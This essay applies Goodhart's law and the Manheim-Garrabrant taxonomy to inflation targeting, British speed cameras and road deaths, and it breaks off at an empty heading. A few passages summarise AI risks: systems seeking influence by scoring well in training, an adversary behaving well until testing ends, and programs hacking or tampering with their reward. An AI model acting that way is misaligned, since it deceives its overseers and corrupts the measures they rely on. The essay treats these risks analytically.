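# Which Goodhart failures death and crash rates escaped, and which capable AI would face

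## Four ways a proxy fails, and why death rates look like exceptions

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to guide decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy, where he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. A shorter version is now better known: "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure". Dan Davies, in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, credits that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The standard example is a school that drills its pupils for the exam and neglects the subject.

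Training an AI system consists largely of pushing a score upward, so the law bears directly on AI. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes where that could lead. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. It is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been helped to find out what is true, and easier to count reported crimes than prevented ones. An easily measured goal can be pursued by trying many things and keeping whatever improves the number, but a hard-to-measure goal requires somebody to understand why an action will turn out well. Institutions already favor what they can count, and machine learning strengthens that tendency because it lets them search through an enormous number of strategies. In Christiano's story, the numbers keep improving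 but slowly stop reflecting what anyone wanted, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Police forces, for instance, end up raising the public's reported sense of security by hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints.

Christiano concedes that, for a while, people can notice when a proxy has gone bad, improve it and ban the worst abuses. He thinks this stops working when the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning and people must find them by trial and error, using some measurable target. He also grants that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying, or like the usual conflicts between owners and the managers they hire.

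The historical reply to this argument is that some of the measures people have pressed hardest still seem to track their goals, which they should not if pressure reliably pulled a proxy away from its goal. Governments have worked for decades to reduce infant deaths and road deaths, and on the face of it, when those numbers fell, fewer babies and fewer road users died. Davies states the idea behind this reply most clearly, although he was writing about management, not AI. He points out that Goodhart was one of the international advisers on the drafting of New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act 1989, so nobody can cite him as an opponent of targets in general. That law created inflation targeting, in which the central bank is responsible for keeping the yearly rise in consumer prices near an announced figure. It took effect in February 1990 and made New Zealand the first country to adopt the system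 formally, according to McDermott and Williams, writing in 2018 for the Reserve Bank of New Zealand.

Goodhart's part in it was a little more complicated. Michael Reddell, in *An expert weighed in on Reserve Bank reform* (2019), describes a six-page commentary that Goodhart wrote for the Bank's board in March 1987. Reddell became manager of the Bank's monetary policy section later that year. Goodhart wanted the Bank to choose its own inflation target, and he was uneasy about separating monetary policy too far from taxing and spending, so his views then differed a good deal from the legislation he later defended in public and before a parliamentary committee. But he also proposed that senior staff receive part of their pay as options that would pay out if the Bank met its target. This strengthens Davies's point, because it shows that the man Goodhart's law is named after was himself willing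 to tie central bankers' pay to a target.

Davies explains the apparent exceptions by returning to Goodhart's original wording, which concerns statistical regularities, or links between something people can observe and something else they care about. He argues that Goodhart's law applies to these intermediate measures, not to the output itself. If a vaccination programme aims to reduce smallpox cases, the number of cases remains a good measure because reducing it is the programme's goal. He would call "teaching to the test" a failure to test the right thing.

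Readers of his post objected that smallpox counts include only cases that somebody detected and reported, so an official can lower the count by testing less or by threatening anyone who reports a case. This seems right. A case is counted only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor recognizes the disease, and the clinic files a report. A change at any of these steps can change the count even if the number of people with smallpox stays the same.

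There are fewer steps between a death and its record. A death is hard to mistake for something else, the family notices it, and in most countries the law requires someone to register it. Deaths are also very close to what people care about in the first place. These two protections, a small gap between proxy and goal and few people handling the count, probably explain why death rates come to mind as counterexamples. Neither protection is complete, because a death *rate* still needs a rule about which deaths to include, a denominator, and usually a hospital, road or official to which the deaths are attributed.

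A list of measures that lasted cannot settle the dispute, if only because anyone who looks for such measures will find some. Christiano's argument depends on a stronger optimizer finding flaws in a measure faster than people can fix them, while his critic assumes that the reasons for past success carry over to AI. Testing either claim means asking how each measure could have failed, and whether something prevented that failure or nobody optimized the measure hard enough to cause it.

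### Goal, proxy, regulator, agent

This section takes its terms from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The goal is what the people using a measure want, and the proxy, or metric, is the number they use to guide their decisions in its place. The regulator is whoever sets or uses the proxy. An agent is anyone who gains or loses depending on the proxy and who may have other aims. Suppose a health ministry wants fewer sick people, counts reported cases and pays clinics according to the count. The ministry is the regulator, fewer sick people is the goal, the count of reported cases is the proxy, and the clinics are the agents.

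In their formal version, the world can be in any of a set of states *s*. Each state has a goal value G(s), which the regulator cannot see, and a metric value M(s), which it can. The regulator picks a threshold *c* and accepts only states in which M(s) is at least *c*. Raising *c* is one way to increase optimization pressure, which is how hard someone searches for a better score and how wide a range of options they search. By their definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when the optimization itself causes the statistical relationship between goal and metric to collapse.

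Garrabrant had already distinguished four mechanisms in a December 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The joint paper keeps all four and subdivides three of them.

### Regressional Goodhart

The simplest model has the metric equal to the goal plus random error:

M = G + noise

Whoever selects for a high M selects for a high G and also for lucky noise. Suppose that goal and noise are independent, that both follow a bell curve around zero, and that both have a variance of 1. The variance of M is then 2, and the goal accounts for half of it. The best estimate of the goal, given a score, is the score multiplied by the goal's share of the variance:

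expected G, given M = 3, is 3 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.5

Something that scores 3 is therefore, on average, worth 1.5. The other 1.5 is luck, and it will not come back next year.

Garrabrant's everyday example is basketball. Height goes with ability and directly helps, yet the best player may be 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse. He calls this by far the most benign of the four failures and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and goal are not exactly the same thing. It is benign because the ranking survives. A score of 3 promises 1.5 and a score of 2 promises only 1, so the higher score is still the better bet. The mistake lies in expecting 3. (That comfort depends on the shape of the noise, a question that later formal work such as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) pursues.)

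One remedy is a more precise proxy. If the noise variance drops from 1 to 0.25, a score of 3 implies an expected goal value of 2.4. A second measurement with independent errors also helps, because the regulator can choose by one and estimate the true value by the other. Knowing how the noise behaves can help most. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a measurement that is always off by exactly 10, upward or downward with equal odds, while the true values mostly lie within a couple of units of zero. A reading of 11.2 then almost certainly means 1.2, and a reading of −8.5 almost certainly means 1.5, so anyone who understands the error can tell that the option with the much lower score is better. Risk adjustment applies the same principle by correcting a hospital's death rate for how ill its patients were on arrival.

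### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pressure pushes the system outside the range where anyone had observed the proxy and the goal going together. Garrabrant's example is the human taste for sugar. Sweetness was a fair sign of nutrition when sugar was scarce, but stopped being one once people could produce as much sugar as they liked.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failure in two. In *model insufficiency* one true relationship holds throughout, but people learned a simplified version of it from a narrow range. They write the metric as the goal plus an error that depends on the state of the system instead of on chance:

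M = G(s) + G′(s)

Suppose the real benefit of eating *x* units of sugar is x − x²/100, but people believe it is *x*. At 5 units the real benefit is 4.75, and nobody would notice the difference. At 50 units it peaks at 25, half of what people believe. At 100 units it is zero, but the proxy has risen to 100.

In a *change of regime* the relationship itself is different beyond some point *a*:

G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a

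Here people may have learned the relationship correctly for every case they saw. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand, so storm damage rises while the reading does not. Height usually goes with basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. His height came from a pituitary disorder, a different process from ordinary growth, so the usual link with ability broke.

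Demski and Garrabrant observe that a proxy may show no sign of breaking under weak optimization and then fail abruptly under strong optimization, so in practice people may get no warning. Regressional error, by contrast, is present from the start, and people can measure it.

### Causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Its three subtypes differ in where the person intervenes.

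With a *shared cause*, some factor X drives both the goal and the metric, and the regulator acts on X. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains general test-taking skill, which had raised pupils' scores on two different tests. Both scores may well rise, but they become less correlated because that skill no longer varies much from pupil to pupil. Further steering by one score now accomplishes less, though Manheim and Garrabrant make clear that the result need not be worse than doing nothing.

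With an *intermediary*, the goal affects X, X affects the metric, and the regulator sets X directly. Garrabrant suggests the example of a person who avoids the doctor because hearing no bad news usually goes with being healthy. He is not sure the example is sound, but it fits this subtype well because illness leads to a diagnosis only through a visit, and skipping the visit prevents the diagnosis but leaves the illness.

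*Metric manipulation* is the bluntest of the three. The regulator changes the number itself, like a teacher who rewrites the grades.

Even a regulator who understands the whole system can destroy a correlation by acting on it. For example, if someone uses wind-speed records to place windmills and builds enough of them in one area, the windmills will slow the wind there and the records will no longer be accurate.

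### Adversarial Goodhart

In the remaining category an agent with aims of its own exploits the proxy. Aspiring professional players might simply lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases by whether the regulator has offered a reward. Where it has not, they speak of *Campbell's law*, after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who held that a social indicator attracts more corruption the more people use it to make decisions. Their model has two lines, with R for the regulator and A for the agent:

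M_R = G_R + X
M_A = G_A × X

The regulator's metric is its goal plus an error X. The agent knows this and favours states in which its own goal multiplied by X is high. For example, a city might score building proposals on quality, with an error that gives glossy presentations higher scores. The consultant who assembles the shortlist secretly wants expensive projects to win, so he keeps only the proposals that are glossy and expensive or plain and cheap. The shortlist as a whole has no bias toward expensive projects. But the city picks the highest scorers, which tend to be glossy and therefore expensive, even though the consultant hasn't altered any scores.

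Where the regulator has offered a reward, the paper speaks of a *cobra effect*, after a story from colonial India, possibly only a story, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Formally the reward adds the regulator's metric to whatever the agent wanted before:

new G_A = old G_A + M_R

The agent then finds another cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or that had never varied before. For example, nobody farmed cobras before there was a bounty. The paper also allows for a non-causal version, in which the reward makes the agent select harder among existing options, which worsens the noise or pushes the system to extremes.

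The two halves of Christiano's essay match this distinction, though he does not use these terms. The first half describes measurable proxies drifting away from what they are meant to track, which can happen without anyone wanting them to fail. The second half describes AI systems that seek influence and score well in training because a good score brings influence. Such a system would be an adversarial agent in the full sense.

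### What critics of the taxonomy say

A reply posted on the forum LessWrong, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, makes two complaints that bear on any attempt to apply the scheme.

One objection is that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart. Seven-footers are better at basketball, on average, than people who are six feet tall. Choosing players by height gives an imperfect team, but height was already an imperfect measure and using it hasn't made it worse, so no regularity has collapsed. The post's author would keep the name for losses beyond the error that everyone knew the proxy contained. This looks historically correct, and Manheim and Garrabrant say themselves that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. The category is still worth keeping, because officials do mistake lucky scores for good ones and spend money as a result. But every imperfect proxy contains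 noise, so finding regressional error in a case should be expected. It is more useful to establish whether anybody mistook the noise for a real effect.

The other complaint is that the "adversarial" category is too broad. It would include both executives who inflate reported earnings and an AI system that seizes control of its own reward signal. It is also defined by who is involved, whereas the other three are defined by statistical or causal patterns, so it is hard to show that the four categories are mutually exclusive or cover every case. Manheim agreed in a reply under the post that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He later took the view that every failure involving several parties is one of the single-party failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

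Krakovna and Kumar ran into the same difficulty in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019), the closest thing to a precedent for sorting real cases this way. They put known AI safety problems into the taxonomy, listing a boat-racing program that circled forever through the same reward markers under extremal Goodhart, and programs that tamper with their own reward function under causal Goodhart. They could not find one place for adversarial Goodhart, because an adversary can exploit any difference between proxy and goal by any of the other three routes.

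### Sorting a case

One way to resolve that difficulty is to use "adversarial" for who makes the proxy fail and the other three labels for how it fails. We can then sort a case by asking three questions.

A case is adversarial if an agent moved the metric for its own purposes. An adversarial case also gets a second label for how the agent did so.

A metric can move by selection, which means choosing among things that already exist, or by intervention, which means changing something. Garrabrant's test for telling them apart is that a causal failure goes away if one picks a case that already has a high score instead of doing something to produce the score.

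Selecting on a proxy produces regressional error when the system stays within the range where people have seen the proxy and the goal go together. If the system moves outside that range, extremal failure becomes possible.

The health ministry's case counts can illustrate every outcome. If a clinic earns a bonus because it had a lucky year, the error is regressional, since the ministry only selected among counts in the familiar range. If the ministry cuts its own testing budget and the count falls, this is causal Goodhart through an intermediary, testing. If a clinic quietly stops testing to earn the bonus, the failure is adversarial, by the same causal route. If vaccination nearly eliminates smallpox and most of the remaining reports are other rashes that doctors have mistaken for it, the count follows the doctors' error rate more than the disease. This is an extremal failure by change of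 regime. If the count falls because fewer people catch smallpox, the proxy has not failed.

Some cases will still fit two descriptions. Demski and Garrabrant consider an AI system that hacks whatever its designers have marked as the source of value, which they think could be an extremal failure, a causal one, or possibly a fifth type. When two labels fit a case equally well, it should get both, because choosing between them would be arbitrary.

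### Four verdicts

Once a failure has a label, there remains the matter of what became of it. Four findings cover the possibilities:

- *Not triggered*: the pressure was there, but the failure had no opening.
- *Contained*: the failure occurred, and people noticed and corrected it.
- *Damaging*: the failure occurred and misled people, or did harm.
- *Untested*: the conditions that would have brought the failure out never arose.

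New Zealand's inflation target is a convenient test case, with stable prices as the goal and the consumer price index as the proxy. Xinhua's *New Zealand annual inflation down to 3.7 pct in Q3* (2026) reports that annual inflation was 3.7 percent in the September 2026 quarter, down from 4.1 percent but still above the target band of 1 to 3 percent. Missing the target doesn't show that the index is a bad measure, and an embarrassing figure is, if anything, mild evidence that the index works. The central bank has a motive to shade the figure because it answers for the index, but it has no means of doing so because a separate agency, Stats NZ, compiles it. For metric manipulation by the Bank, the verdict is therefore "not triggered". The verdicts are inferences from the record, and no source cited here states them.

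Petrol prices had risen 19.1 percent in a year, largely for reasons outside the Bank's control, and this added noise to the headline rate by pushing it up. The noise counts as "contained" because Stats NZ also published what the rate would have been with petrol prices unchanged, 3.2 percent, which lets a reader allow for the shock.

The index was never tested against the kind of adversarial pressure that Goodhart's scheme of paying executives in options would create. Reddell notes that the governor's salary never depended on the inflation target, despite a later myth that it did. Nobody knows how well the index would have held up if officials' personal fortunes had depended on it, so it would be a mistake to count this as a success.

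All of these verdicts depend on the choice of goal. One of Davies's readers suggested that targeting may be weakening the old link between two percent inflation and a good economy. Reddell was struck that Goodhart never mentioned lost output in his 1987 paper, although British unemployment had reached three million during the disinflation of the 1980s, partly because of monetary policy. The index has done respectably if the goal was stable prices, but the case is much more doubtful if the goal was general prosperity, and the same thirty-odd years of data could then support a harsher verdict. So the goal has to be fixed before the sorting starts, and it has to be the one people had at the time.

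"Untested" is the verdict most easily mistaken for good news, because the record shows no failure whether something blocked it or nobody provoked it. The two cases support opposite forecasts. If separate bookkeeping kept the central bank away from the index, it might also restrain a stronger optimizer, as long as the separation holds. If nobody put pressure on the index, the record doesn't show that any safeguard worked. Demski and Garrabrant think the four failures tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They place adversarial failure last partly because an adversary has reason to behave until testing is over. They also warn against assuming that Goodhart's law is beaten when only some of the four have been dealt with. If they are right about the order, a measure under moderate pressure for decades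 would have been exposed to the early failures many times but perhaps never to the late ones.

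## Road deaths and the choice of speed camera sites in Britain

Peacetime road deaths in Britain peaked at 7,985 in 1966. According to a UK Parliament history, the decline since then came from a combination of a drink-driving limit in 1967, compulsory seat belts (1983 in the front, 1991 in the back), better junctions, clearer hazard markings and safer cars. In 2010 the yearly total fell below 2,000 for the first time since records began. In 2025 it was 1,538, the lowest outside the pandemic according to the trade magazine Highways.

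The totals understate the change because traffic grew so much. According to Our World in Data, the number of deaths rose between 1950 and 1966, but the death rate was already falling because the number of registered vehicles almost tripled. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gives a rate of 4.7 deaths per billion vehicle miles for 2024, 15 percent below 2014. Over that decade, traffic grew by 7 percent and deaths fell by 10 percent.

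The American record is less impressive. The federal series began in 1975 with about 3.35 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. By 2025 the rate was 1.10, the second lowest in the series according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. But the rate in 2014 was 1.08, so the last decade brought no net progress. Deaths fell from 42,721 in 2022 to 36,640 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* has the newest figures, which are 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. Britain's rate for 2024, in the same units, was 0.47.

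The goal is fewer people killed or hurt on the roads, and the proxy is the number of deaths, either in total or per mile. The clearest failure was in the casualty counts for particular stretches of road rather than in the national figures.

### Cameras went where luck had been bad

Britain's first speed cameras came into use in 1992, and their numbers grew quickly between 2001 and 2005 under a national programme. Local partnerships of police forces, highway authorities and courts ran the cameras and recovered their costs from the fines. Allsop (2010) describes the rule for choosing sites in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, a review for the motoring charity the RAC Foundation. A site needed a minimum number of injury collisions, and of people killed or seriously injured, in recent years. It also needed a history of speed-related collisions, a certain level of speeding, and no other obvious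 remedy.

Putting speed cameras where people get hurt is sensible, but a high recent casualty count can come from bad luck as well as from a dangerous road, and the bad luck will probably not repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is a simple case of regressional Goodhart.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a typical site has 2 serious collisions in a three-year period. Sites differ in how dangerous they really are, and their true rates follow a gamma distribution (a lopsided curve that never goes below zero) with shape 2 and mean 2. Around its true rate, each site's count varies by chance in the way that rare independent events do, which is the Poisson distribution. For this combination, the best forecast after one period of data is

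expected next count = (2 + recorded count) / 2

A site that recorded 6 collisions has an expected next count of 4, so its collisions should fall by a third even without a camera. A site that recorded none has an expected next count of 1, an increase that no one would publicise. Each forecast is halfway between the site's own count and the average of 2, because in this example half the variation between sites is real and half is luck. The split was the same in the earlier example, where a score of 3 was really worth 1.5.

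If the authority installs a camera at the site with 6 collisions and 3 occur in the next period, the before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 50 percent. The camera accounts for only the drop from 4 to 3, which is 25 percent.

The official evaluation of the British speed camera programme's first four years, published in 2005, covered more than 4,000 sites. TransportXtra's *Cameras ‘do save lives’* (2010) reports its main results as 42 percent fewer people killed or seriously injured and 22 percent fewer injury collisions. The figures allowed for the national downward trend, but the evaluators conceded that regression to the mean had contributed to both.

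Allsop estimated in several ways how much of the fall in casualties would have happened without cameras. For one estimate, he used counts that some partnerships sent him from the three years before the baseline period, which was the period against which the evaluation had measured improvement. These earlier counts totalled 757, with some partnerships counting people killed or seriously injured and others counting collisions of that severity. If the total had followed the national trend, it would have fallen to about 681 in the baseline years, but it rose to 910. The excess of 229 is a quarter of the baseline total, so on this evidence a quarter of the baseline casualties would have disappeared without cameras. Allsop warns that these partnerships were not a representative sample.

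He also estimated the effect from speed, a useful check because a run of bad luck with collisions does not distort speed surveys in the same way. Research on many kinds of road suggests that the number of people killed or seriously injured varies with at least the cube of average speed. Average speed fell by about 16 percent at fixed urban cameras, so the cube relationship gives expected casualties of 0.84³ = 0.59 of the old number, a fall of 41 percent. Mobile cameras barely changed average speeds, yet casualties at their sites fell by a third.

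| Type of site | Recorded fall in people killed or seriously injured, after allowing for trend | Fall predicted from speed alone | Allsop's judgement of the camera's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, urban | 46.8% | 41% | 35–40% |
| Fixed, rural | 62.4% | 22% | 30–50% |
| Mobile, urban | 34.9% | 10% | 15–30% |
| Mobile, rural | 33.8% | 6% | 15–30% |

The speed predictions are for typical roads. The partnerships chose sites with a history of speed-related collisions, where slower traffic should do more good than elsewhere, so Allsop set most of his estimates above the predictions. He concluded that the cameras had saved around 1,000 people from death or serious injury in the year to March 2004, and that switching them all off in 2010 would result in about 800 more people a year being killed or seriously injured.

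### Which average should a site return to?

The standard correction is the Empirical Bayes method, which works like the formula above. It takes a weighted average of the site's own record and the average for similar sites. The hard part is deciding which sites are similar. Allsop quotes an analyst who would "gladly allow for regression" to the mean if given an appropriate mean.

Two other researchers, Mountain and Maher, applied the method to 216 urban sites from the official evaluation. At the mobile camera sites, this cut the estimated fall in fatal or serious collisions from 51.6 percent to 17.6 percent. Their comparison group was ordinary classified roads with 30 and 40 mph limits in six counties. Allsop objected that engineers and police officers who knew the local roads had picked the camera sites, so those sites were probably more dangerous than average even in a normal year. If so,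 the correction was too large.

The estimated effect of a camera depends on which group the site is assumed to come from. Suppose the site with 6 collisions came from a more dangerous group with an average of 4 (a gamma distribution with shape 4, which keeps the weights equal). Its expected next count is then 5, not 4. If the site records 4 collisions after the camera arrives, two analysts using the same collision data and formula will disagree: the one who expected 4 will say that the camera did nothing, and the one who expected 5 will credit it with a 20 percent reduction.

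Measuring again would be cleaner because it avoids the question. Transport Scotland notes that the ideal baseline is a three-year period after the decision to install a camera, since nobody has selected those years for being bad. This rarely happens, understandably, because an authority would be reluctant to identify a dangerous road and then watch it for three years.

Allsop (2013), in *Guidance on Use of Speed Camera Transparency Data*, partly solved the problem. In 2011 the government had told local authorities to publish yearly collision numbers for each fixed camera, going back to 1990. The long record let him compare each site with its own earlier years and estimate separately how far collisions had risen just before the site was selected. He also divided each site's collisions by those in the surrounding area, which removed local trends.

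The estimated reduction in the number of people killed or seriously injured near cameras fell from about 43 percent in the 2010 work to about 22 percent in the 2013 analysis. In the RAC Foundation's *Cameras save lives*, Allsop writes that the figure of 800 a year would have been accompanied by a second estimate of about 420, which would have had more weight because it used better analysis of more data. The difference between the studies must have come from something other than regression to the mean, because both found that casualties in the selection years were about a third above normal, which implies a fall of about 25 percent back to normal. The studies used different sets of areas, with only three in common, but Allsop thought that this alone was probably not enough to explain the difference.

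The effect of fixed cameras in Thames Valley, one of the nine areas, was also disputed. Allsop's revised analysis found that they had reduced fatal or serious collisions by 14 percent. In 2014 Dave Finney, a critic of the cameras, published a different analysis in which they had increased such collisions and had reduced collisions of all severities by little or nothing. According to the RAC Foundation's *Speed camera data* (2019), Allsop then reran his figures in a form as close to Finney's as the data allowed and got a reduction of 6 to 10 percent. The change from 14 percent was not statistically significant, and he stood by his findings. Finney was advocating a method that divides a site's history into four periods, but Forster's *Evaluating road safety schemes* (2014) reported that two papers using the method reached contradictory conclusions.

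The average effect across all nine areas therefore looks fairly secure, but the effect in any single area looks much less so. In September 2014 somebody pointed out to Allsop that the collision numbers for 26 Staffordshire cameras were implausibly large, and it turned out that the website he had taken them from had shown them in error. Without those numbers, the average fall in fatal or serious collisions was still 22 percent.

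The regressional failure was damaging at first. In June 2004 a minister reported a 40 percent reduction in deaths and serious injuries at camera sites (Hansard, 2004). The figure came from the programme's three-year evaluation, which critics faulted for not allowing for regression to the mean. People then noticed the error and corrected for it, so the later verdict is "contained", though not completely. According to a critical commentary in TransportXtra, a senior official at Transport for London defended the capital's cameras with evidence from the 2005 evaluation, although his staff had received a newer analysis of London's own data in October 2014. Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) still found some evidence of regression to the mean at 50 mobile camera sites in North Yorkshire and York.

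None of this affects the national total, because Britain isn't selected for having had a bad year and chance variation is small relative to the total. Chance variation in a count is roughly its square root, so for 1,600 deaths it is about 40, or 2.5 percent. Luck could not explain the fall from 7,985 deaths to 1,538, but a single year's change can still be mostly luck. The drop from 1,602 deaths in 2024 to 1,538 in 2025 is only slightly larger than the typical chance difference between two such years, which is about 56.

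Death counts for smaller groups of road users need more care. With around 80 cyclists killed in a year, chance alone moves the count by about 11 percent, which is as large as the fall reported in road.cc's *Cycling deaths on UK roads down by 11%* (2026).

### Safer streets or emptier ones

A camera can also lower the collision count at its own site without making anyone safer. Drivers may switch to another road and crash there instead. Some brake at the camera and speed up afterwards, which can itself cause crashes. These causal failures would make safety appear to improve more at the site than across the network. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005) therefore separated the effect of lower speeds from that of lower traffic volumes when they evaluated speed management schemes. In an early trial in West London, casualties fell across the wider road network as well as at the cameras, which is hard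 to explain if crashes had merely moved. In Allsop's later data, collisions near 21 cameras had risen enough to deserve investigation, but across the programme as a whole it seems fair to call the causal failure "contained".

The more serious causal objection concerns children and applies to the national figures. Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg made it in *One False Move* (1990), a study of how freely English children could move about. In 1971, 80 percent of seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult. By 1990 the figure was 9 percent, and parents gave traffic as a main reason for not letting their children go out alone. Child road deaths fell steeply over the same period. *One False Move* argued that this was because the roads had become so dangerous that parents no longer let children near them alone, although officials could present the fall as proof that the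 roads had become safer.

In the taxonomy, this is causal Goodhart through an intermediary. Dangerous traffic kills children only if they are out in it, so a society can reduce deaths either by making traffic less dangerous or by keeping children away from it. Individual parents did the second without orders from any regulator. They had no interest in the statistics, so the case isn't adversarial.

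Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. Children kept indoors are not killed by cars, so if the goal is strictly fewer deaths and injuries, the proxy was accurate. If people wanted streets that children could safely use, the proxy was misleading, and the verdict is "damaging". Politicians who quote a falling death toll usually mean that the roads are safer, which is closer to the second goal.

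Dividing deaths by distance walked is the obvious way to account for people walking less, and the Department for Transport now does this for pedestrians. Between 2014 and 2024, pedestrian deaths per mile walked fell by 30 percent, while the number of deaths fell by only 8 percent. On these figures, deaths did not fall merely because people walked less. But the rate covers only the miles that people still walk. If parents forbid the most dangerous routes first, the rate will fall even though no road has changed.

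### Deaths and serious injuries have started to part

An extremal failure would require deaths to fall so low that they no longer correlated with the other harms they used to indicate. Two harms worth checking are serious injuries and the deaths of people outside cars.

Pedestrians in Britain have mostly shared in the improvement, but motorcyclists have not. The Health Foundation describes pedestrian deaths as on a downward trend since 1984, and they fell again from 409 in 2024 to 364 in 2025. Motorcyclist deaths were the same in 2024 as in 2014, then rose from 340 to 386 in 2025, a quarter of all road deaths. In the United States, Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026) reports that cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high in 2025, while total deaths fell by 6.7 percent. Some of that may reflect more cycling, since the count is not adjusted for miles ridden. Still, the figures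 show that a national total made up largely of people in cars can improve while deaths in another group rise.

Serious injuries in Britain tracked deaths well between 2014 and 2024, falling by 15 percent while deaths fell by 10 percent. But in 2025 deaths fell by 4 percent while the number of people killed or seriously injured rose by 4 percent to 29,918, according to the research organisation TRL (2026). Jervis gives 31,853 for the year to June 2026 in *UK’s battle for safer roads is in deadlock*.

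Trends in deaths and serious injuries could plausibly stay apart, because stronger cars and better emergency care can save people without preventing the crash. NHTSA is supporting programmes that let ambulance crews give blood before patients reach hospital, and it cites research in which this cut deaths by 37 percent among trauma patients with severe bleeding. Those lives saved are a real gain, but many of the survivors will be counted as seriously injured instead of killed, so the death rate will become a less and less reliable guide to how many people are badly hurt.

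Eighteen months of figures are too few to show whether this is happening in Britain, partly because serious injuries are harder to count than deaths. The extremal failure looks "not triggered" so far for pedestrians. It may be under way for serious injuries, but officials publish the figures for deaths and serious injuries side by side, and the government's new road safety strategy sets a combined target of cutting them by 65 percent by 2035. If the two figures really are diverging, the failure has a good chance of being "contained".

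### Who records a road death

British police forces record road casualties on a standard form and send the data to the Department for Transport, which publishes them. Ministers would like lower numbers, but they do not attend the crashes. A police officer who does attend has little to gain from hiding a death, and would have to hide it from the family, the hospital, the coroner and the registrar as well. (Other countries arrange this differently, and Chinese police counts of road deaths have a more troubled history.)

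In the United States, the National Safety Council provides a second check. It is a non-profit organisation that compares its own count with official mortality statistics. Its *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* put deaths in the first half of 2026 at 18,460, about 1,700 above NHTSA's figure, because they also count deaths that occur off public roads or up to a year after the crash. Both organisations report a fall, one of 2 percent and the other of 2.5 percent.

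The experience of National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and main trunk roads, is also reassuring, because it suggests that the company did not control its own figures. Its target was to halve the number of people killed or seriously injured on its network from the 2005–2009 average, and the official statistics show that it missed, with a reduction of 37.5 percent. The department had revised the baseline down from 3,100 to 2,999, which made the company's result worse. Against the old baseline, the reduction would have been 39.5 percent.

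For deaths, adversarial failure was "not triggered", because the people with a motive had no means. Serious injuries are harder to count reliably, because the law does not oblige people to report every injury collision to the police, and somebody has to judge whether an injury is serious. Changes in how some police forces record severity have already required the department to adjust its figures back to 2004. This is why Highways, using the 2024 figure as first published, found a rise of only 1.5 percent in 2025, while TRL found 4 percent. Nobody seems to have intended these problems. But the new target covers about 29,000 people a year, nearly all of them injured rather than killed, and how their classification will hold up under a decade of pressure is "untested".

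### The same measure for robotaxis

People now also judge AI drivers by crashes per mile. The largest peer-reviewed comparison of 2025 came from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

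Crash rates over the same distance are comparable only if the driving is similar, so a robotaxi that drives city streets should not be compared with a national average that includes motorways and country roads. The researchers took human crashes from the same areas, kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street where Waymo operated, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drove most. They also raised the human figures to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This is risk adjustment, and as with the camera sites, the result depends on choosing the right comparison group.

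Unlike in Britain, an interested party supplies both figures used to calculate the crash rate. A federal order requires the robotaxi company to report its own crashes, and the company also supplies its mileage, while the crash data for human drivers come from police records. The comparison of minor crashes is probably biased against the company, because it has to report small bumps that two human drivers would settle between themselves. Serious crashes are much harder to leave out, because they involve an injured person, a police report and often a lawsuit.

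Deaths would be the hardest number to manipulate, but they are too rare to be very useful at this scale. At the American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. A fleet would need to drive roughly 270 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was lower. Below that distance, researchers have to compare injuries and airbag deployments instead.

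## Crash-test ratings and driver deaths in the United States

Carmakers can design a car to do well in a crash test, but they cannot easily hide driver deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit organisation funded by American car insurers, has crashed new models and published ratings since 1995. Good results can earn a model a Top Safety Pick award, which its maker can advertise. Here the institute is the regulator, its rating is the proxy, the carmakers are the agents, and the goal is fewer people killed or hurt in crashes. Researchers can check whether better ratings came with fewer deaths by using a federal record of fatal crashes, which neither the institute nor the carmakers compile.

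### How a car earns its rating

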